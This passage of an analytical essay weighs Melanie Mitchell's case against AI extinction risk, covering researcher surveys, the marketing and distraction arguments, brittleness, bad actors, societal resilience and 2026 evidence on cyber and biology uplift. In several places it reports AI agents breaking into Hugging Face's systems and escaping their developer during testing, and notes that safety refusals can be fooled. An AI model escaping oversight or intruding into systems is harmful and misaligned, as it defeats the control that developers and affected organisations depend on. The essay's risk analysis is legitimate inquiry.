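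The wording of the question made an even bigger difference. When respondents were asked for the year in which the chance would reach 50%, their answer was about 17 years away. When they were given specific years and asked for the chance by each, the 50% point was 34 years away. When they were asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, which ought to be nearly the same thing, the date moved to 2116.

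Answers this unstable cannot support any confident forecast, including "not for decades". Byrnes similarly argued against Mitchell that nobody should be 99% sure that human-level AI is more than 30 years away, since 30 years before the debate people were boasting about home computers with 8 megabytes of memory. He also argued that 30 years counts as foreseeable, because governments already plan for the climate of 2100.

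Mitchell never put her confidence at 99% in the debate, and von Wendt says she declined to give any number. That is understandable if she thinks such numbers are meaningless, but people deciding how much to spend on safety need at least a rough idea of whether she means one chance in twenty or one in a million.

### Distraction and marketing

Mitchell argued in both her opening and closing statements that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI is already causing, such as disinformation and bias. This argument cannot show that the motion is false. If the risk of extinction were 10%, it would deserve attention, so the argument works only for someone who already thinks the risk is tiny.

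Byrnes objected that by the same logic climate change is a distraction from obesity. One of his readers replied that public attention is limited, so it matters a great deal where it goes. Byrnes accepted that there are trade-offs. But ranking problems requires estimating how big each one is, which brings back the disagreement about probability.

It is also uncertain how much the two concerns compete. More than half of the researchers in the 2023 survey thought that AI's effects on misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. So AI researchers as a group can evidently worry about both. The survey provides no evidence about newspapers and parliaments, which can attend to fewer issues.

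Mitchell also suggested a commercial motive for the talk of extinction, telling Griffiths that it is "great marketing to say that your AI system is powerful enough to destroy humanity". Others raised the same suspicion in September 2026, after Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the odds at over 10% within a decade. His post came weeks before a share offering that could value the company at $2 trillion, and many people took it for either a public-relations blunder or deliberate fear marketing, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

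A company's commercial interest is a good reason to discount what its staff claim about its products. But Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic has no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control, which seems unlikely to attract investors. The marketing explanation also fits Bengio, a university professor, much less well than it fits a company about to sell shares.

### Do half of AI researchers expect a 10% chance of extinction?

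In early 2023, a claim about expert opinion was spreading. The technology critic Tristan Harris stated it on his website as "Half of AI researchers believe there's a 10% or greater chance" of humans going extinct because they cannot control AI. Tegmark used a version of it in *Time*, and Mitchell fact-checked the claim in a newsletter post that year.

The claim came from a 2022 survey. Sundin, who recommended Mitchell's post to his readers, set out the numbers in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* (2023). The organisers contacted 4,271 people who had published at two machine-learning conferences, and 738 responded. Only 162 answered the question that Harris and Tegmark relied on, which asked how likely it was that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Half of them, or 81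 people, said 10% or more.

Sundin objected that this was a response rate of 4%, from a group that did not represent AI researchers in general. He also noted that a broader question, about extinction or disempowerment from AI advances of any kind, had 149 answers and a median of only 5%.

The figure of 4% is misleading, because the response rate that matters is the overall one, 17%. In *FAQ*, a defence of the surveys she leads, Katja Grace explains that the organisers show most questions to a random selection of the respondents so that they can include more questions. In the 2023 survey, which worked in much the same way, people answered on average 96% of the questions they saw. The 162 were therefore probably close to a random sample of the 738, and chance alone would shift the figure of 50% by no more than about eight points either way.

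The difference between the two medians is more troubling. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Yet the median answer to the narrower question was twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, and some of the gap may be chance, but it suggests that the answers are rough impressions rather than careful estimates.

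The 2023 survey addresses the complaint about size. Grace and her colleagues wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading venues, and nearly everyone who took part answered some version of a question about extinction. The median answer was 5% on most versions and 10% on one. The share who gave at least 10% ranged from 41% to 51% on the questions about extinction or disempowerment, and was 38% on a question about how good or bad the overall effects would be, according to IFLScience. "Half" is therefore the top of the range, and "between about two fifths and half" would be a fair summary.

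About 85% of those contacted still did not take part. If all of them thought the risk was zero, only 6% to 8% of the whole group would put it at 10% or more. That assumption is very unlikely to be true, because the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and few people dropped out when they reached the questions about extinction. Grace also found the same 5% median among respondents who had hardly thought about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, so people who were already worried do not explain the result.

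Margaret Mitchell, the AI ethics researcher, raised a different concern in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. She was invited to take the survey but didn't, because she generally doesn't answer strangers who email her asking for extra work. She suspected that the survey attracts more junior people, who get less email or are keen to be heard. She also pointed to conferences on AI and ethics, which were not among the six venues. The sample may therefore include few researchers who specialise in present harms.

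O'Donovan and colleagues later ran a survey that was about 50% larger, but only 4% of the people they contacted responded, according to Grace. Tech Brew (2025) reports that in what appears to be the same survey, 51% of researchers agreed that AI research will inevitably lead to artificial general intelligence and 24% disagreed. Four in ten opposed developing AI as fast as possible, and 29% supported it. Neither result measures the risk of extinction. The question about general intelligence also included no date, so someone who expects it in 300 years could have agreed.

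The larger survey had enough respondents to meet the objection that too few people answered. The objection that the answers are poor evidence about the risk itself still holds, and Grace and her colleagues largely accept it, warning that experts in AI research are not experts in forecasting. But the surveys refute a reassuring belief that Grace says was once common, that nobody who works on AI is worried about extinction. They also make it harder to dismiss the worry as marketing, since most of those who expressed it were answering questions about AI in general and had no product to promote.

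## Whether AI without understanding can cause a catastrophe

Somebody could accept everything Mitchell says about understanding and still think that AI might destroy civilisation. The lack of understanding supports her conclusion only if a further premise is true:

1. Present AI systems lack humanlike understanding.
2. Nothing without humanlike understanding could pose an existential threat.
3. So present AI systems do not pose one.

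Mitchell never states line 2, but the argument fails without it. The premise is fairly easy to test, because people have long experience with dangerous things that have no understanding.

### A virus, a chess program and an automated weapon

Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century, though the virus had no aims and no understanding of the world. It spread because its structure happened to suit human cells. Health workers eradicated it by the end of the 1970s because they understood it well enough to run a vaccination campaign, which the virus could not understand or plan around. A lack of understanding is therefore a weakness in a long struggle, as Mitchell would expect, but it did not prevent an enormous number of deaths first.

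A chess program beats people who are trying their hardest, even though it has almost none of their knowledge of the world. It can do this because chess has exact rules and both players can see the whole position. Most human conflict is different, but some of it is closer to chess than to diplomacy. A program attacking a computer network, for example, often gets immediate feedback on whether a move has worked, and may be able to try thousands of others if it hasn't.

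The automated weapon is the most worrying case. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Its satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, partly because he thought that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. This was common sense in Mitchell's meaning, since he applied what he knew about people's reasons to a situation that was new to him. A machine that launched a counterattack whenever the satellites reported missiles would have had no such doubts. The warheads would have supplied all the destructive power, and the machine only the bad decision. (Petrov's superiors might also have hesitated, so nobody knows how close the world came to war.)

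The premise is therefore false as it stands. A narrower, more plausible premise is that a machine would have to understand people well to take control from them while they resisted. That would be a reason not to expect a takeover by present systems, but it would not apply to accidents or to people who use AI as a weapon.

### Machine stupidity

Mitchell herself doesn't seem to believe the broad premise that AI without understanding can't cause a catastrophe. Near the end of her 2019 book, she quotes the economist Sendhil Mullainathan, who was "far more afraid of machine stupidity than of machine intelligence" because stupidity creates a "tail risk", a small chance of an extreme outcome. A machine can make good decisions for years and then fail spectacularly on a rare event that its training data did not include. (Goodreads' *Artificial Intelligence Quotes* lists the passage under Mitchell's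 name, but *Aaron reviewed Artificial Intelligence by Melanie Mitchell* credits Mullainathan.)

Years of good decisions also make people less watchful. Mitchell discussed this in March 2025 in a public conversation with the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, which they published as *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*. She said that people keep their hands on the wheel of a bad self-driving car but come to trust a better one, until it slams on the brakes because of a stop sign pictured on a billboard.

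A more reliable car could crash more often if its driver pays less attention. Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake every 100 miles, and its nervous driver catches all but one in a thousand. It crashes once every 100,000 miles. A much better car makes a mistake only every 10,000 miles, but its driver has started reading and catches half of them, so it crashes once every 20,000 miles, five times as often. But a car that made one mistake in a million miles would be safer than either, even if its driver caught none of them.

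Professionals also trust AI when they shouldn't. Narayanan pointed out that courts had punished many lawyers for filing documents with citations that a chatbot had made up. He thought the press had stopped covering such cases because they had become so common. Lawyers have good reason to check their citations, and checking one is easy, so people are likely to catch even fewer mistakes where checking is harder.

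"Jagged Intelligence", Mitchell's Yale Review essay, describes an unevenness in AI abilities that helps to explain why people misplace their trust in these systems. A person with one skill often has similar ones, so a doctor who diagnoses a rare disease can presumably recognise a common one. This inference is unsafe with a language model, which is also poor at estimating when its answers may be wrong. A hospital that tested a model only on its hardest cases could easily misjudge how it would perform on the rest.

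The "dangerous unknowns" in the essay's subtitle, which the journal wrote, therefore mostly concern reliability. Mitchell's remedy is better testing and closer supervision. In a March 2026 radio interview, she had repeated her old warning about misplaced trust. KPCW's *AI sounds smart but still doesn't understand* summarises the interview.

### Whether these harms have a ceiling

The essay mentions AI's "most pressing dangers" but doesn't say how bad the worst of them could be. It refers directly to a threat to human existence only once, in a discussion of metaphors. Mitchell writes that people who think of AI as a tool might regulate it like a medical device or a car, while those who think of it as an agent that may go "rogue" will want more aggressive rules, such as limits on the computing power developers may use for training.

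Mitchell is right that metaphors influence laws. In her example from copyright, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, defended training on copyrighted books by comparing it to a person reading textbooks, an argument that would sound odd if applied to a library. But how dangerous something is doesn't depend on whether people see it as an agent. People don't see nuclear reactors as agents, and governments still regulate them much more strictly than cars.

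Mitchell has come closest to setting an upper limit on AI's harms in a 2023 exchange with Griffiths, who asked whether AI might amplify all the other pressures on an overburdened world until it became the last straw. She replied that disinformation, bias and economic disruption would not "rise to the level of existential". She was judging these harms mainly by their own size rather than by how they might worsen other problems. A society that no longer agrees on basic facts may handle a pandemic or a border crisis badly, so disinformation could contribute to a disaster much larger than any it would cause alone.

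A brittle system can also do more damage when many people rely on it. If a thousand banks each used a different program to approve loans, their mistakes would partly cancel out. If they all used the same model, a single strange input or a change in the economy could make them all fail in the same way at once. That would still be a long way from the end of civilisation, but the damage a model could do depends on what people have connected it to, ranging from very little for film recommendations to almost unlimited for control of nuclear weapons.

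Concentrated power is perhaps the hardest of these harms to limit. Narayanan raised it in the 2025 conversation, saying that the industry was "amassing more and more power" while public trust declined. Mitchell also complained that computer scientists and engineers were the ones deciding how people should use AI. In the Yale Review, she calls for society to decide collectively what AI is for.

AI could make a dictatorship more durable. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, police and clerks, who sometimes refuse to obey. A drone can fire on a crowd without any humanlike understanding of what it is doing, and that lack of understanding is an advantage to whoever gives the order. A tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would arguably count as damage beyond recovery, even if it killed relatively few people. AI may never make such a regime possible, but Mitchell's reasons for thinking that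 machines lack understanding don't rule it out.

Mitchell's claim that AI without understanding can do only limited harm depends on how well society can absorb and repair the damage, as does her answer to the threat from people who want to do harm.

### Bad actors

When Mitchell told Griffiths that the bad actor scenario was the only plausible one, she was choosing among the routes to extinction that her opponents had proposed. "Only" is too strong, because the Petrov incident could have ended in catastrophe even though nobody on duty that night wanted one. Two governments that hand more and more military decisions to fast, brittle machines, each for fear of being slower than the other, could start a war without a terrorist or a rogue superintelligence. Mitchell has warned against this kind of misplaced autonomy, so adding it to the list would fit her views.

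She next claimed that AI does not give people "some new, incredibly powerful way to destroy humanity". In the debate itself, according to Video Highlight, she argued that information about making weapons was already online, and that an attack would succeed only if a series of highly improbable things happened. She is right to compare AI with what an attacker could do anyway. A chatbot that only repeats published information adds nothing, but one that can tell an amateur why his last attempt failed may add a good deal, because he could otherwise get that sort of help only from an expert.

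Tegmark thought AI would speed up the discovery of every other dangerous technology, including bioweapons. Bengio said that once very powerful AI is easy to get, somebody will almost certainly misuse it. LeCun replied that people have had countermeasures against bad actors since the beginning of technology. He told Griffiths that the good people are more numerous and better funded, so they will have the more powerful AI.

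Narayanan gave a more specific version of LeCun's reply. He thought that in many cases AI did not change the balance between attackers and defenders. Hackers have had automated tools for finding software flaws for ten or twenty years. Surprisingly, these tools often helped defenders more, because developers could run them first and fix the flaws before releasing a program. Mitchell said she agreed with all of this.

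This is a good argument about new software from a careful company. But a small hospital or water utility may run old programs that nobody updates, and an attacker needs to find only one unfixed flaw. Defenders are in a still weaker position in biology, because protecting people against a new virus takes much longer than updating software. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and the first large vaccination campaigns in Europe and North America began eleven months later, which was extraordinarily fast.

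The Yale Review essay also contains a point against Mitchell's optimism. She asks how a system trained extensively to refuse dangerous requests can "be easily fooled" into providing the prohibited information. Those refusals are one of the safeguards against malicious users, and they are unreliable if AI is as brittle as she says.

### Resilient and fragile

Mitchell's main reply is that society has many other barriers, the layers of institutions and technologies that protect people "in some way against any sudden shock".

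Layered defences are powerful because their effects multiply. If an attack has to get past five independent defences, each of which stops nine attempts in ten, only one attempt in 100,000 succeeds. But an attacker's improvements multiply too. If AI helps the attacker enough that each defence stops only eight attempts in ten, about one in 3,000 succeeds, roughly thirty times as many. A modest advantage at each layer may therefore matter a great deal. The calculation also assumes that the layers fail independently. If all five depend on the same electricity supply or software, one failure may disable them all.

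Mitchell's own field has studied this problem for decades, and its findings give her mixed support. In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000), Réka Albert, Hawoong Jeong and Albert-László Barabási simulated damage to networks in which most points have few links and a few hubs have very many, a pattern they also found in the internet. Removing 5% of the points at random hardly changed the average path length between the remaining ones, but removing the 5% with the most links doubled it. Mitchell explained this combination of strength and weakness in her 2009 book *Complexity*. Accidents mostly strike at random, whereas a bad actor chooses targets, so a society's survival through centuries of accidents doesn't show that it would survive attacks on intelligently chosen targets.

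Networks that depend on one another can be weaker than each would be alone. Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues analysed this in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2010), using the example of a 2003 blackout in Italy. Power stations shut down, which cut off parts of the communication network that controlled other power stations and caused more stations to fail.

But Italy had its electricity back within about a day. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals, and people restored most of the important services within days. These events show the fragility that network science predicts, but the simulations leave out the engineers who repair systems and the hospital staff who switch to pen and paper. Europe even survived the much harsher Black Death, which killed at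 least a third of its population, with kingdoms, universities and a Church still in place.

Recovery has usually depended on help or knowledge from places the disaster spared. Griffiths mentioned the Maya, whose way of life collapsed after repeated crop failures, and suggested that modern society has more redundancy. In some respects it does, since a country with a bad harvest can buy grain abroad. But this trade also spreads shocks from one continent to another, and a disaster that struck everywhere at once would leave fewer people able to help.

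Dependence on AI could reduce this resilience. Narayanan compared the problem to autopilots. A pilot who suddenly has to take over is often confused for a moment, and people who rely on machines for long enough may lose the skill altogether. If nurses forget how to run a ward without the software, the hospital loses one of Mitchell's layers, and nobody will notice until the software fails.

Complex-systems research therefore gives fairly good support to the modest claim that destroying a civilisation is much harder than doing it terrible damage. An attack that killed 1% of humanity would kill 80 million people and probably leave civilisation standing. But the research doesn't establish a general law that large societies survive, and Mitchell has not said what sort of shock a large society could not survive.

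### The evidence on added power

The evidence that became available in 2026 points in different directions for computer attacks and for biology.

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. Under OpenAI's 2025 definition, a model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI said it would limit the full abilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests.

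OpenAI made the designation itself, but it had to restrict the product as a result, so boasting is a less likely explanation. If the designation is roughly right, the claim that AI adds no special power no longer holds for computer attacks. The bug-finding tools that Narayanan had in mind still needed a skilled person to turn a flaw into a working attack, and a model at this level would do that too. The July break-in at Hugging Face had already shown that OpenAI's agents could get into a real company's systems.

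The designation doesn't show that attackers have gained more than defenders. Defenders with access to Astra can look for flaws in their own systems, and restricting access could give those among the testers a head start. The ability to break into critical systems is also not the same as the ability to end civilisation. An attacker who shut down a country's electricity for a day would cause chaos and some deaths, but to cause a catastrophe by keeping it off for a year, he would have to keep defeating the people trying to restore it.

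In biology, the best direct test is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a set of tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic code. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. The main measure was the share of people who completed the core steps, which was 5.2% with the models and 6.6% without them. Chance could easily explain a difference this small.

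Mitchell has a good explanation for a result like this. She told Narayanan that the "expert systems" of the 1980s disappointed people because experts cannot put much of what they know into words for a machine. Laboratory work requires a lot of this tacit knowledge. A model can describe how to keep cells alive, but the description doesn't give anyone steady hands or the ability to notice when a culture looks wrong. The trial also fits her complaint to Quanta Magazine about what the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls the tyranny of tasks. AI can do well on separate tasks without being able to do a job, as radiologists have found, and building a weapon is a job in this sense.

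The trial is weaker evidence of safety than its main result suggests. The percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could have missed even a doubling of the success rate. People with access to the models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. For example, 69% of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, a gap just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from a modest reduction to more than a doubling.

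The models were also more than a year old by the autumn of 2026, and the participants were novices. A trained biologist already has the manual laboratory skills and may lack only one piece of specialist knowledge. A machine that is good at separate tasks could supply that knowledge without being able to do the biologist's whole job.

Mitchell's claim about added power was a reasonable reading of what AI could do in 2023. It still fits what is known about beginners in a laboratory in 2025, but it has become hard to defend for computer attacks. The evidence in neither field shows that AI has given anybody the means to destroy humanity.

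### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor reach a conclusion much like Mitchell's by a different argument. They published "AI as Normal Technology" in April 2025 and have since written a series of essays that build on it. They use "normal" to mean that AI will change the world through people and institutions, which will largely set the pace. The word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

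Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish what a system can do from the power it has over its surroundings. After a new ability appears in a laboratory, somebody has to turn it into a product, and then organisations have to adapt to it. Factory owners took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they first had to rearrange their factories. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous, because regulators and customers there demand proof of reliability. They think no threshold of capability will suddenly transform society, and Narayanan told Mitchell that asking whether a piece of software is an artificial general intelligence is a "category error".

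This argument doesn't depend on machines lacking understanding, so it can still hold after advances in AI that would weaken Mitchell's. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that a model understands the mathematics it proves and still ask who gave it the authority to launch a missile. Narayanan also doesn't share Mitchell's view that a mind needs a body. In January 2026 he wrote that Moravec's paradox, the saying that what is easy for people is hard for machines and vice versa, is "neither true nor useful". Mitchell repeated a version of the paradox to Quanta Magazine that July.

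Narayanan and Kapoor also differ from Mitchell on misuse. She has mostly doubted that AI adds much to an attacker's power, whereas they accept that people will misuse it and ask where to put the defences. They compare making a model that nobody can misuse to making a computer that nobody can use for bad things. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether it is for marketing or fraud, but a mail filter can check the link inside it. They therefore prefer to strengthen the targets of attacks. They also argue that restricting advanced AI to a few companies would make society more fragile, because everyone would then depend on the same few suppliers. Networks with hubs have the same weakness, and the argument links the concern about concentrated power to the concern about brittle machines.

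Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for uses that need somebody's permission. A hospital can refuse to install an unreliable program, and an airline regulator can forbid one. Criminals don't seek approval, so slow adoption offers little protection against them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't need to be adopted either, because they escaped while their developer was still testing them. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that ordinary engineering measures, such as better monitoring and tighter permissions, would have contained those agents. That is quite possible, but then safety depends on people taking these measures in time.

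Competition may also weaken the gatekeepers. A government that would never let an unreliable system fly passengers might put one in charge of its air defences if it believed a rival was about to do so. This is a problem for Mitchell's position too, and here each argument is incomplete without the other. Mitchell's gives a reason to refuse such systems, because a machine without common sense might have trusted the false satellite warning in 1983. The other argument identifies where someone must refuse, but it cannot guarantee that anyone will.
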